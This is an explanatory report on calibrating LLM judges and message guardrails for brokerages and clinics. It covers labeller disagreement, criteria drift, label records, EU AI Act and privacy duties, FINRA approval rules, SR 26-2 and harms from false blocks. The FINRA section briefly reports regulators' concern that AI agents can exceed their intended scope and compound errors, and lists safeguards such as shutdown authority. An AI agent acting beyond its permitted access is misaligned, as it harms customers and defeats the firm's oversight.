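A single label has a large effect in a small calibration set. MLflow promotes calibrated judges for use across "millions of evaluations", but its example code runs on as few as ten labelled traces. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* also accepts ten, although it recommends 50 to 100 for better results. Adding labels doesn't always reduce the effect of a wrong one. If the software shows the judge the most similar stored cases, it will retrieve the mislabelled case for the messages that case most resembles.

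### Who is qualified to label?

Labelling the ibuprofen reply takes clinical knowledge, but checking whether a reply is polite does not. A clinic can therefore divide its rubric between office staff, who label tone, and a physician or pharmacist, who labels medication advice. Qualified people still disagree, especially about borderline cases.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) measured this among 115 US pathologists in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. The pathologists matched an expert panel's diagnosis 75% of the time overall, with 96% agreement on invasive cancer but only 48% on atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Diagnosing a slide is different from judging a message, so these figures can't predict how often physicians would disagree about the ibuprofen reply. However, Seegmiller and colleagues compared clinicians'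 replies to the same patient messages and found that they varied widely.

For financial compliance, the nearest figure is the 86.9% raw agreement among Dou and colleagues' three specialists before they discussed their labels.

A shared rubric doesn't remove disagreement between experts. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) asked five experts in AI for chemistry to grade 30 answers from an assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca. The experts could see the same written definitions throughout. Their agreement on whether answers were complete was 0.63 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, but it was between 0.12 and 0.27 on relevance, structure and whether the assistant had stayed within its scope.

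The experts also graded five of the answers twice, and gave the same grade 82% of the time. Five answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that some disagreement arises because individual experts grade inconsistently. An operator can measure this inconsistency with little extra work by putting a few old cases back into each labeller's queue.

### What to do when labellers disagree

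The simplest solution is a majority vote. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if all three misread the rubric in the same way, they will all choose the wrong label.

A majority vote can also hide that people are applying different rules. In the AstraZeneca study, one expert marked 1 of the 30 answers as falling short of the assistant's scope, while another marked 13. Granqvist and colleagues attributed this difference to different readings of the rubric and noted that the lenient readings dominated the majority vote. They later gave the judge examples of human grading, which raised its overall alignment with the majority from 0.80 to 0.86. A compliance officer who saw only those two numbers would not know that the experts read one of the criteria differently.

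In adjudication, a senior person or a discussion settles each disagreement. This suits questions that have a right answer under a rule, such as whether a reply implies a guarantee. But the final label looks just as certain as one that everyone chose immediately, and the most senior person may have won the discussion without the best reason. Dropping unresolved cases was sensible for Dou and colleagues' benchmark, but a brokerage that did the same would have a test set without the kind of message its guardrail is most likely to get wrong.

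The operator can instead keep every vote and reason, measure the guardrail separately on unanimous and disputed cases, and escalate new messages that resemble the disputed ones. Someone still has to decide whether each message goes out, and the reasons matter as much as the votes because a two-to-one vote doesn't show whether the third person misread the draft or noticed something the others missed.

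For regulated messages, it makes sense to combine these methods by having a qualified adjudicator choose the final label and keeping the original votes beside it. The operator would have to adapt its software, because the sample tests from MLflow and Databricks use only the first human label they find on each trace.

### When the labeller's standard changes

Criteria drift is a change in a labeller's standard as she sees more outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The paper describes EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging an LLM's outputs, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automated checks that best match those grades.

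In a small study, nine industry practitioners changed their criteria as they graded outputs. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted criteria they already had. The study did not involve regulated messages, but it challenged the assumption that an operator can write a complete rubric first and then simply apply it.

Calibration tools now treat changing standards as normal. MLflow, for example, presents repeated calibration as a way to keep up with them. But repeated calibration can go wrong if the software mixes labels from before and after a change in standards. Databricks' example retrieves up to 100 traces from a project without checking which version of the rubric the labeller used.

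Suppose a labeller at the brokerage accepts the phrase "a low-risk fund" on Monday. By Thursday, she has read twenty replies that used it for funds that had lost money, and she starts to reject it. Her new standard may be better, but the calibration set now contains contradictory labels for the same phrase, and she has changed the brokerage's compliance policy without anyone deciding to change it.

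The brokerage could ask labellers to report such changes before applying them. If a compliance officer agrees with the new standard, she can issue a new version of the rubric and have someone relabel the earlier cases. Repeating old cases also helps, because drift tends to make a labeller steadily stricter or more lenient, while random inconsistency goes in both directions.

### What a label record should contain

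If someone challenges a label a year later, the operator should be able to show who made it, why, and how it affected the guardrail. The table compares what such a record should contain with the published code examples for loading existing labels into the MLflow and Databricks tools.

| What to record | Why it matters | In the published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | If one label is wrong, someone can check that person's others | Marked as human, but the name given is that of a dataset |
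| Qualification | Shows whether the labeller could judge the medical or legal point | Missing |
| Rubric version | Shows which standard the labeller applied | Missing |
| Reason | Helps separate a misreading from a difference of judgement | Databricks includes one but allows a blank; MLflow has none |
| Date | Places the label before or after a change in policy | Databricks records the date of calibration, not of the label |
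| Adjudicator and original votes | Shows whether anyone disagreed | Missing |
| Resulting change to the guardrail | Connects the label with later verdicts | Databricks records how many traces it used, not which ones |

These examples are short demonstrations, and the software may store some of these details elsewhere. An operator can also add details of its own, but one that copied the examples unchanged would struggle to explain a disputed label.

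The last row is the hardest to add later. Each time the brokerage updates its guardrail, it could save the old and new versions, a list of the labels used, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. If a label later proved wrong, the brokerage could find every version the label had influenced and search the traces for affected messages. If the guardrail were a retrained classifier, the brokerage would at least know which period to search.

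Existing guidance offers little help in deciding who answers for the labelled cases. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, reviewed standards and regulations relevant to AI agents in drug development, including the EU AI Act. Many mentioned audit trails or event logs, but few defined how to reconstruct what a system had done between receiving a task and producing its output. The researchers also treat human review as a safeguard that needs testing, and the same principle applies to labelling.

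### Which checks are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act's rules on labelling, logs and human oversight cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which excludes many ordinary message checks.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they include evaluating people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls. The European Commission gives examples that help place message systems:

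| What the system does | High-risk use? |
|---|---|
| Scores a person's creditworthiness for a loan | Yes |
| Helps applicants understand or complete a credit form | No, if it plays no part in the credit assessment |
| Classifies customers to assess whether a product suits them | Not under the credit rule, if it plays no part in assessing creditworthiness |
| Judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service | Yes |

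A guardrail that checks the fund reply is therefore probably not high-risk, though that could change if it were part of a larger system. The law firm William Fry explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is a high-risk use. A bank that used one assistant to answer questions about funds and to score loan applicants might have to treat the whole assistant as high-risk.

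The ibuprofen reply is harder to classify. In 2026, the EU changed the Act's definition of a "safety component" to focus on components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and those whose failure would endanger people or property. A guardrail that stops dangerous advice about medication seems to fit that definition. But this would make it high-risk only if it belonged to a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that simple medical devices that manufacturers certify themselves fall outside this category. If the clinic's drafting tool isn't a medical device, its guardrail probably falls outside the category too.

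These classifications could still change. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). Even the final version won't be binding. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the guidelines.

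As of December 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament keeps up to date.

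Systems already in service on those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't specify whether a series of small corrections could add up to such a change. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Some lighter duties already apply to systems that aren't high-risk. Operators must support the AI literacy of staff and others who run AI systems for them, which could include contract labellers, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the Omnibus didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

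### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides duties for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it, while the deployer uses it. A bank that builds a high-risk check for its own use under its own name is both provider and deployer.

The provider is responsible for the data. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires suitable practices for preparing training, validation and testing data, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If the system doesn't involve training a model, these rules cover only the testing data.

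The law could therefore treat the same correction differently depending on how the operator uses it. If a provider retrains a classifier on the fund reply's label, the label is training data and the rules clearly apply. If software instead stores the reply as an example for an LLM judge to read, without retraining, it is less clear whether the label needs the same care, even though the effect on customers could be identical. The rules would still cover the label if it were part of the test set.

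Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and Article 19 requires them to do so for at least six months. Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

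Those logs might show that the guardrail passed the fund reply, but not why a labeller had accepted a similar one. The label may also affect verdicts long after six months. An operator should therefore keep each label record as long as any version of the guardrail uses the label, plus the period for bringing a complaint.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can monitor and override, with attention to automation bias. Deployers must then assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that an organisation chart won't prove they have done so. The deployer needs to show who the reviewer is, what she can decide, when she must step in and what happened when she did.

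None of these articles names a person who must answer for a label. The provider, as a company, must answer for the data behind a high-risk system. The Act does not require labellers to hold a professional qualification, and no licensed reviewer has to approve a new calibration set. For a guardrail that is not high-risk, the Act makes no one responsible for the labels.

An operator can fill that gap by making one person responsible for approving changes to the calibration set. Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, who recommended that technical, business and governance staff share responsibility for validation, because engineers alone cannot answer for how a system is used. Sharing the work is sensible, but it recreates the gap if everyone can assume that someone else checked the labels. At the brokerage, a compliance officer could approve each release after an engineer confirms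 the test results.

### When a correction makes the operator a provider

A deployer that changes a system enough can take on the provider's duties, including those for data. The European Commission's *Article 25* describes three ways this can happen:

- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
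- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third could surprise an operator. Suppose a bank takes a general-purpose LLM judge that checks the tone of letters, then rewrites the judge's rubric to assess whether applicants can repay a loan. The bank may have become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it changed only a page of text.

Routine corrections are less likely to have this effect. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the vendor's assessment covers weekly rubric updates within set limits, those updates should not count, but retraining the guardrail on a new type of customer might. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office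 was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the modified system but must still help the new one. Since the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes sharing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A provider that refuses can now be fined. But a vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator should check for such a restriction before building on the vendor's product.

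### Reusing customer and patient messages

The most useful calibration cases are real messages, which customers and patients wrote to get an answer, not to train software. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an operator needs a legal basis for using personal data and must not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Using the messages to check the quality of the operator's own replies is closer to the original purpose than letting a vendor use them to improve a product for other clients. The operator must also use no more data than it needs, so a labeller judging the fund reply shouldn't see the customer's account number.

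Health data has stronger protection, but one exception allows its use for providing health care and managing health services, which could cover calibrating a clinic's guardrail. The exception requires the people who handle the data, or the professional responsible for them, to be under a duty of secrecy. In practice, this may restrict who can label patient messages more than the AI Act does, but it doesn't require labellers to be able to recognise a dangerous drug combination.

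The AI Act also contains a narrow permission to use sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. In the Omnibus, the European Union extended it to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk, because bias can arise there too. A clinic could use such data to check whether its guardrail blocks more replies to patients from one ethnic group, but not to improve the guardrail generally.

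To use this permission, the clinic must first establish that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work. It can't give other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out sending the messages to an outside labelling company. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Deletion makes the correction harder to defend later, because an auditor could read the labeller's reason but not the message it referred to.

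Deletion causes a similar problem under the GDPR, which in some cases lets people have their data erased. The clinic can easily delete a message that its software stores as an example, but it can't easily remove the message's influence on a retrained model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The clinic can reduce the risk by having a clinician write a fictional message that raises the same issue, labelling that, and leaving the original out of the calibration set. However, the fictional version may lose the odd wording that confused the guardrail.

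In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA gives providers more freedom to use patient information. A clinic can generally use it for quality assessment and improvement without asking each patient, but must limit it to the minimum necessary. A vendor that labels the messages needs a contract called a business associate agreement, and can use the information only as that contract and the law allow. To train a guardrail for other clinics on the messages, the vendor would usually need patients' authorisation or data that no longer identifies them. It can remove the identifying details itself only if the agreement permits.

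Removing those details can also remove the evidence for a label. One of HIPAA's two methods requires deleting 18 types of identifier, including nearly all dates more specific than the year. If a patient writes that she stopped taking warfarin on 3 March and asks on 5 March whether ibuprofen is safe, a labeller who cannot see the dates may be unable to judge the reply, because the answer depends on how long ago she stopped. Under the other method, an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, which might allow the clinic to replace the dates with "two days ago".

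### What contracts should settle

Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply tools or services for it, probably including labelling companies. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, so an operator can't expect such an agreement for a tool like MLflow. The article doesn't determine who owns the labels or who pays if they are wrong.

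Standard terms for LLMs cover some of this. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, gave customers ownership of the model's outputs but prohibited using them to develop competing models, except for models that classify data and that the customer didn't distribute or sell. Under those terms, a brokerage could have used an LLM judge's verdicts to train its own guardrail, but a vendor planning to sell the guardrail would have needed to check whether it counted as a competing model. Terms change, so an operator has to keep the version that applied when it created the labels.

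If a vendor's staff wrote the labels, the brokerage should make sure that it can keep using the labels, the reasons and the individual votes after the contract ends. If the brokerage's own staff wrote them in a vendor's software, the contract should state whether the vendor may use them to improve guardrails for other clients. A reviewer's reason can reveal confidential policy even when it contains no customer data.

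Contracts also need separate clauses for correction and compensation. Redoing faulty labels may cost the vendor a few dollars per case, but a promise to do so doesn't oblige the vendor to find the guardrail versions that used those labels, retest them or compensate a customer who relied on a bad message. Contracts with labelling companies are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many include any of these further duties.

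The brokerage can at least require the vendor to report a faulty label within a set time and identify other labels by the same person. It could also ask for evidence of labellers' qualifications and the right to relabel a random sample. These terms are much easier to negotiate before the first batch is labelled than after the vendor has deleted the individual votes.

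## What must a financial firm do when software approves or blocks a message?

A US brokerage can use software to screen everything it sends, but FINRA's rules require a registered principal, not software, to approve most mass communications. In July 2026 FINRA proposed letting each firm decide which messages a principal must read before they go out. Until a new rule takes effect, a brokerage's duties depend mainly on how many people receive a message and whether it promotes anything.

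### Which messages need a principal?

Rule 2210 sets the standards for what brokerages write to the public. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) summarises its three classes of written communication:

| Class | Who receives it | Review before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail customers within 30 days | A registered principal must approve it, with some exceptions |
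| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days | The firm designs its own review |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm designs its own review |

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a retail investor as anyone who isn't an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account. The rule therefore also covers a chatbot on a brokerage's public website.

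All three classes share the same content standards. A message must be fair and balanced, and it can't contain false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading statements. A promissory statement such as "Your money will be there when you need it" is therefore prohibited however many people read it.

FINRA clarified in May 2024 that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of these three classes, depending on the nature and number of the recipients, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies guidelines around AI, chatbot communications* (2024). According to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, an individual exchange between a retail investor and a chatbot is probably correspondence, while a standard answer that reaches more than 25 retail investors in a month is probably a retail communication.

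The fund reply went to one customer, so it is probably correspondence, which the brokerage can send without a principal's approval unless its own procedures require it. But if the model gives 26 customers almost the same answer within a month, the brokerage may have sent a retail communication that nobody approved. The brokerage could not have known when it sent the first reply that 25 more would follow. It is also unclear how similar generated replies must be to count as one communication. A cautious brokerage could search its traces every day for repeated passages and send those to a principal.

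Some retail communications don't need approval in advance, mainly posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote a product or service. For example, a firm could send "Your sale settles on Thursday" to thousands of customers without a principal reading it.

Rule 3110 still requires a firm to supervise messages used without prior approval, through a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. For correspondence, the firm can review a risk-based selection. If it doesn't review all correspondence before use, it must train staff in its procedures and check that they follow them. Just opening a message doesn't satisfy the rule's review requirement. The firm's records must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem.

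### Can software stand in for the principal?

Software currently can't approve a retail communication that needs pre-use approval, because FINRA's rule requires approval by an "appropriately qualified registered principal", which means a person. According to FINRA's FAQ on the rule, a principal's authority to approve also depends on their type of registration, so software shouldn't send an escalated message to whichever principal is free.

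A guardrail can still reject bad drafts before the principal sees them, sort the queue by risk or highlight a doubtful sentence, but passing the guardrail doesn't count as approval. Having the software release drafts that a principal hasn't rejected within an hour probably wouldn't count either, because nobody has approved them.

A brokerage can keep approval practical by having a principal approve a library of standard answers and letting the model choose among them. The brokerage loses some flexibility, and the model can still choose the wrong answer. If the model also rewrites the text, the principal's approval may no longer cover what the customer receives.

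Software can do much more with correspondence. FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them. Its 2026 oversight report adds only that a firm relying on such tools for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its policies. Neither statement sets a maximum error rate. A brokerage whose guardrail misses half of all violations could therefore claim to have considered accuracy, but it would have trouble showing that its supervisory system was reasonably designed.

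The firm is responsible for the message whether a person or a model wrote it. FINRA describes its rules as technologically neutral, as it did in Regulatory Notice 24-09 in June 2024.

Supervision gets harder when the software can act as well as write. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms told FINRA they used generative AI, double the share a year earlier. FINRA singled out AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human involvement, because they can exceed their intended scope and compound their own errors. Its suggested safeguards include narrow system access, no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, detailed activity logs, and clear authority to shut an agent down.

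A guardrail on messages can't replace these safeguards. If an agent sells a customer's bond fund and then drafts a misleading confirmation, the guardrail can block the confirmation, but the fund is already sold. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, lists agents that hold conversations and others that monitor trading for misconduct, so firms may soon use agents both to do work and to check it. He also warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. His article creates no new requirements.

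### The proposal to end mandatory approval

Notice 26-14 would replace the approval requirement with procedures that each firm writes. The firm would decide which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use, and its procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that all retail communications meet the content standards. FINRA lists eight factors to consider, and the right-hand column applies them to an AI-drafted reply.

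| Factor | Example for an AI-drafted reply |
|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and the firm's familiarity with it | A leveraged fund needs more care than a savings account |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message | Hard to apply when a model wrote it |
| Whether it recommends or promotes something | "This fund would suit you" |
| Whether it promotes a product from an affiliate or third party | A fund run by the brokerage's parent company |
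| Whether it appears tailored to a person or audience | Nearly every chatbot reply |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | "The fund has paid about 5% a year" |
| Medium and distribution method | One faulty passage that the model repeats to thousands of customers |
| History of problems with the product, service or method | Past audits that found false passes on bond funds |

The fund reply quotes past performance and addresses a customer's own plans. If the brokerage sent it widely enough to make it a retail communication, sensible procedures would probably still require a principal to review it. A settlement notice, by contrast, has almost none of the risk factors.

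A firm that stopped reviewing everything in advance would instead have to train staff in its procedures, document the training, monitor whether staff follow the procedures and deal with any failures. It would also have to keep evidence of all this and show it to FINRA on request. FINRA expects the new policies, training and surveillance to cost money, especially at first, and would let firms keep reviewing everything in advance if they found that cheaper or more suitable.

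FINRA gives two AI-related reasons for the change. It can be hard to tell which standard applies to a generated message, and the speed and volume of such messages make the problem worse. At two minutes each, reading 10,000 messages would take 333 hours, more than eight people could do in a normal working week.

If a firm considered a message low-risk, a guardrail could become the only check on it before it reached the customer. Principals would still have to approve some communications, including research reports for retail investors and anything the firm files with FINRA. The proposal doesn't settle how much software may do for communications that still need approval. FINRA asks firms how they use AI to "generate, supervise, review or approve" communications, how people oversee that work and what difficulties they face. It also asks how FINRA can help firms work more efficiently with AI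 while protecting investors.

Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA appears to have taken no further public step by early December. FINRA would still have to file a final proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so approval remains mandatory.

### What FINRA's filing figures show about human approval

FINRA's data suggest that principals approve many noncompliant communications. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, some before use and others within 10 business days of first use, and a principal must approve each one before the firm files it. FINRA staff reviewed 177,399 required filings from 2023 to 2025 and classed 24% of those made before use and 10% of those made afterwards as noncompliant. Roughly 18,000 noncompliant communications had therefore already passed human review.

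These percentages don't show what share of violations principals missed, because FINRA doesn't see the drafts that principals reject. Suppose principals approve 1,000 communications and 100 of them are noncompliant. They might have received 1,000 violating drafts and stopped 900, or received 111 and stopped 11. The noncompliance rate is 10% either way, but they caught 90% of the violations in the first case and only about 10% in the second.

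The 24% figure also mostly reflects inexperienced firms. In their first year, FINRA members must file all widely distributed retail communications before use. The results differ when these firms are counted separately. Figures marked "about" are calculated from FINRA's rounded percentages.

| | Filings | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Before use, firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889 (69%) |
| Before use, all other firms | 3,206 | about 190 (6%) |
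| After use | 172,898 | about 17,300 (10%) |

Without the new firms, filings made before use have a lower noncompliance rate than later ones. The gap between 24% and 10% therefore does not show that pre-use filings are generally worse or that review before use is useless.

The sample is also limited to communications that firms had to file, and 150,295 of them concerned investment companies such as mutual funds. It excludes correspondence, which probably includes most individual chatbot replies. The 593 firms filed an average of 299 communications, but half filed eight or fewer, so a few large filers dominate the results. "Noncompliant" can mean a technical fault as well as a misleading claim.

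There was also no comparable group of firms that skipped approval, so we can't tell from the figures whether violations would rise without it. The figures are consistent with the experiments in which physicians missed many errors in AI-drafted replies. An operator shouldn't assume that someone with a professional registration will reliably detect faults.

FINRA's review of communications filed after use is too slow to protect the first customers who receive them. The firm has 10 business days to file, and in 2025 the review took another 15 business days on average, so a bad message could circulate for about five weeks before the firm received FINRA's letter.

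### Supervising the message or the model

Two commenters on the proposal support ending mandatory approval but disagree about what should replace it. In the comment letter *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Gupta (2026) argues that firms should supervise the system that produces the messages. Gupta, who works in model risk and wrote in a personal capacity, calls reviewing any one of ten thousand generated messages "theater." Gupta recommends testing the system for violations of Rule 2210 before use, monitoring its live output, sending high-risk messages to people and having someone independent of the business challenge the results.

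The ICFDT (2026), which issues credentials to people who work in derivatives and oversee AI in investment, argues that firms can't apply the factor about the preparer's qualifications because they would have no way to document their judgement. For AI-generated messages, it wants FINRA to apply that factor to the person who carried out or supervised the validation, and to have firms record who that was. The ICFDT discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gave weight to credentials.

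Recording a name would help an examiner find out who approved a guardrail. But it wouldn't show that the person had tested the guardrail properly or could have stopped its release.

Gupta's approach addresses the guardrail's errors more directly, but people would still have to read messages. When violations are rare, they would have to label thousands of sampled messages to measure how well the guardrail works, rather than approve messages in a queue.

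Gupta also relies on the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, even though it excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance appeared in April with the backing of the two other main federal bank regulators. It replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks' use of models since 2011.

### Three checks under SR 26-2

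A large bank could use any of three kinds of check to stop replies that guarantee a return, and SR 26-2 would treat these checks differently.

| Check | Does SR 26-2 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule against "guaranteed" | No | A model, as defined, excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| A classifier trained on labelled replies | Probably | The guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic |
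| An LLM judge with a rubric | No | Generative AI is out of scope |

A bank that replaces its classifier with an LLM judge therefore moves the check outside the guidance, even if both would block the same replies. If it uses a classifier to select messages for an LLM judge, the guidance covers only the classifier. It is harder to tell whether the guidance covers some guardrails, such as a language model fine-tuned to return only a risk score. That model does a classifier's job with generative technology, and the guidance doesn't define where generative AI begins.

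The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools that SR 26-2 excludes. The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't addressed to independent brokerages.

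Several of its practices would still suit an LLM judge. Validation normally comes before first use, and monitoring continues as products and customers change. "Effective challenge" means that objective experts examine the model and have enough standing to get it changed. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to validate vendors' products, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret. It generally treats models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others, which would justify testing a compliance check closely.

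Outcomes analysis is harder to apply because it compares a model's output with what happened in the real world, and a blocked message has no outcome. Fully validating each change is also harder, because software can store a reviewer's correction as a new example within seconds and validation would take far longer. A bank could limit which corrections take effect immediately, run a regression test on each batch and save full validation for larger changes. It would also have to set its own error limits, because SR 26-2 contains none.

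For a brokerage, FINRA's 2026 oversight report supports Gupta's idea better than SR 26-2 does. FINRA suggests that firms consider a "supervision, governance or model risk management framework" for generative AI. The "or" makes model risk management one option rather than a requirement.

### Which records must a brokerage keep?

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires a brokerage to keep sent and received communications relating to its "business as such", along with any approvals. It must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. FINRA's rules also require records of details such as the dates a retail communication was used and the name of the principal who approved it. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, interprets the retention requirements as covering AI-generated content, including chatbot messages.

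These rules clearly cover the customer's question and the brokerage's reply, but they don't mention guardrails or calibration sets. The table shows a reasonable interpretation of how they apply to the rest of a trace.

| Item | Must the brokerage keep it? |
|---|---|
| The customer's question and the reply sent | Yes, if they relate to its business as such |
| A principal's approval | Yes, with the name and date |
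| A reviewer's override | Yes, if it is part of the required evidence of review |
| The guardrail's verdict | Unclear, but necessary if the firm relies on it as evidence of supervision |
| The full prompt, including instructions and account data | Unclear, but FINRA suggests that firms consider logging prompts |
| A draft that the guardrail blocked | Unclear, because nobody sent it to the customer |
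| A label used for calibration | No rule requires it by name |

Blocked drafts are the hardest case. Rule 17a-4 also covers communications within the firm, so a draft that the software forwards to a reviewer may be covered. A draft that the software blocks and immediately regenerates looks more like an unfinished calculation. But a brokerage that deletes such drafts can't later check whether the guardrail was right to block them or count the false blocks.

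SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's trade association, asked FINRA to define more clearly what firms must preserve, particularly the phrase "business as such", because digital channels have greatly increased the volume of customer communication. In Notice 26-14, FINRA asks what difficulties firms have in supervising and storing automatically generated factual messages, such as account balances, order updates and margin notifications. Neither changes what firms must keep now.

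The proposal would make records of verdicts and overrides more important. A firm that let a guardrail release low-risk messages would need evidence that its procedures worked as written, and the sent messages alone couldn't provide it. The firm would also need to show which version of the guardrail checked each message, what the verdict was and whether anyone overruled it. Labels would matter too if the firm cited its measured error rates as evidence.

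The SEC allows firms to store required electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or in a system that keeps a complete audit trail of changes. A trace database that lets an engineer overwrite an old verdict without keeping the original would meet neither standard.

A brokerage also has to capture a message before it can review or store it. If staff use a new messaging app that the archive doesn't cover, neither the guardrail nor the reviewer can check those messages. FINRA's *Communications with the Public*, from the 2026 oversight report, lists similar failures to supervise paid social media influencers and keep records of what they posted for firms.

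### When a false block breaks a rule

Blocking an acceptable message can create a violation. Suppose the brokerage has a fixed rule against the phrase "lose money". The model drafts a balanced reply that describes a bond fund's returns and adds, "You could lose money if you sell within a year." The rule blocks the reply, the model rewrites it without the warning, and the new version passes. The customer gets an unbalanced message, which breaks Rule 2210. After every rewrite, the brokerage should check that the final message still contains the required warnings.

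A false block can also delay a message that someone needs urgently. If a customer doesn't receive a notice to add money to a margin account, the brokerage may sell her investments to cover the shortfall. In the 10,000-message example, the guardrail blocks 490 acceptable messages. If 5% of them are urgent, such as margin notices or complaint replies, it delays about 25 urgent messages.

Filters on incoming messages can keep a firm from seeing complaints. An angry customer who swears at the chatbot may trigger a filter for abusive language, and the brokerage may never read her complaint. FINRA requires firms to identify written complaints, keep records of them for at least four years and report statistics on them each quarter. The software should therefore send any blocked incoming message that could be a complaint to a person.

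FINRA's proposal focuses less on the harms of blocking messages. All eight of its factors concern the risk of sending a message, although firms can add others. The filing statistics have the same limitation, since they count only messages that firms used or planned to use. A brokerage that judged its guardrail by these measures could improve its results by blocking more messages.

A brokerage can reduce the harm from false blocks by treating urgent messages separately. For each urgent type, a principal could approve a short standard notice that goes out if the guardrail blocks the generated version. A person would then review the blocked message by a set deadline. The brokerage could also count false blocks by message type, because an overall rate of 5% might include a much higher rate for risk warnings.

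When rules change, blocks that were correct can become errors. FINRA has traditionally restricted projections of investment returns, and PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposed a change because it considers such projections inherently misleading in most circumstances. According to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), the SEC has since approved changes that will let brokerages share targeted returns. Once the changes take effect, a guardrail that blocks every projection will stop some permitted messages, so the brokerage will have to update the guardrail and relabel the affected cases.

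### The United Kingdom

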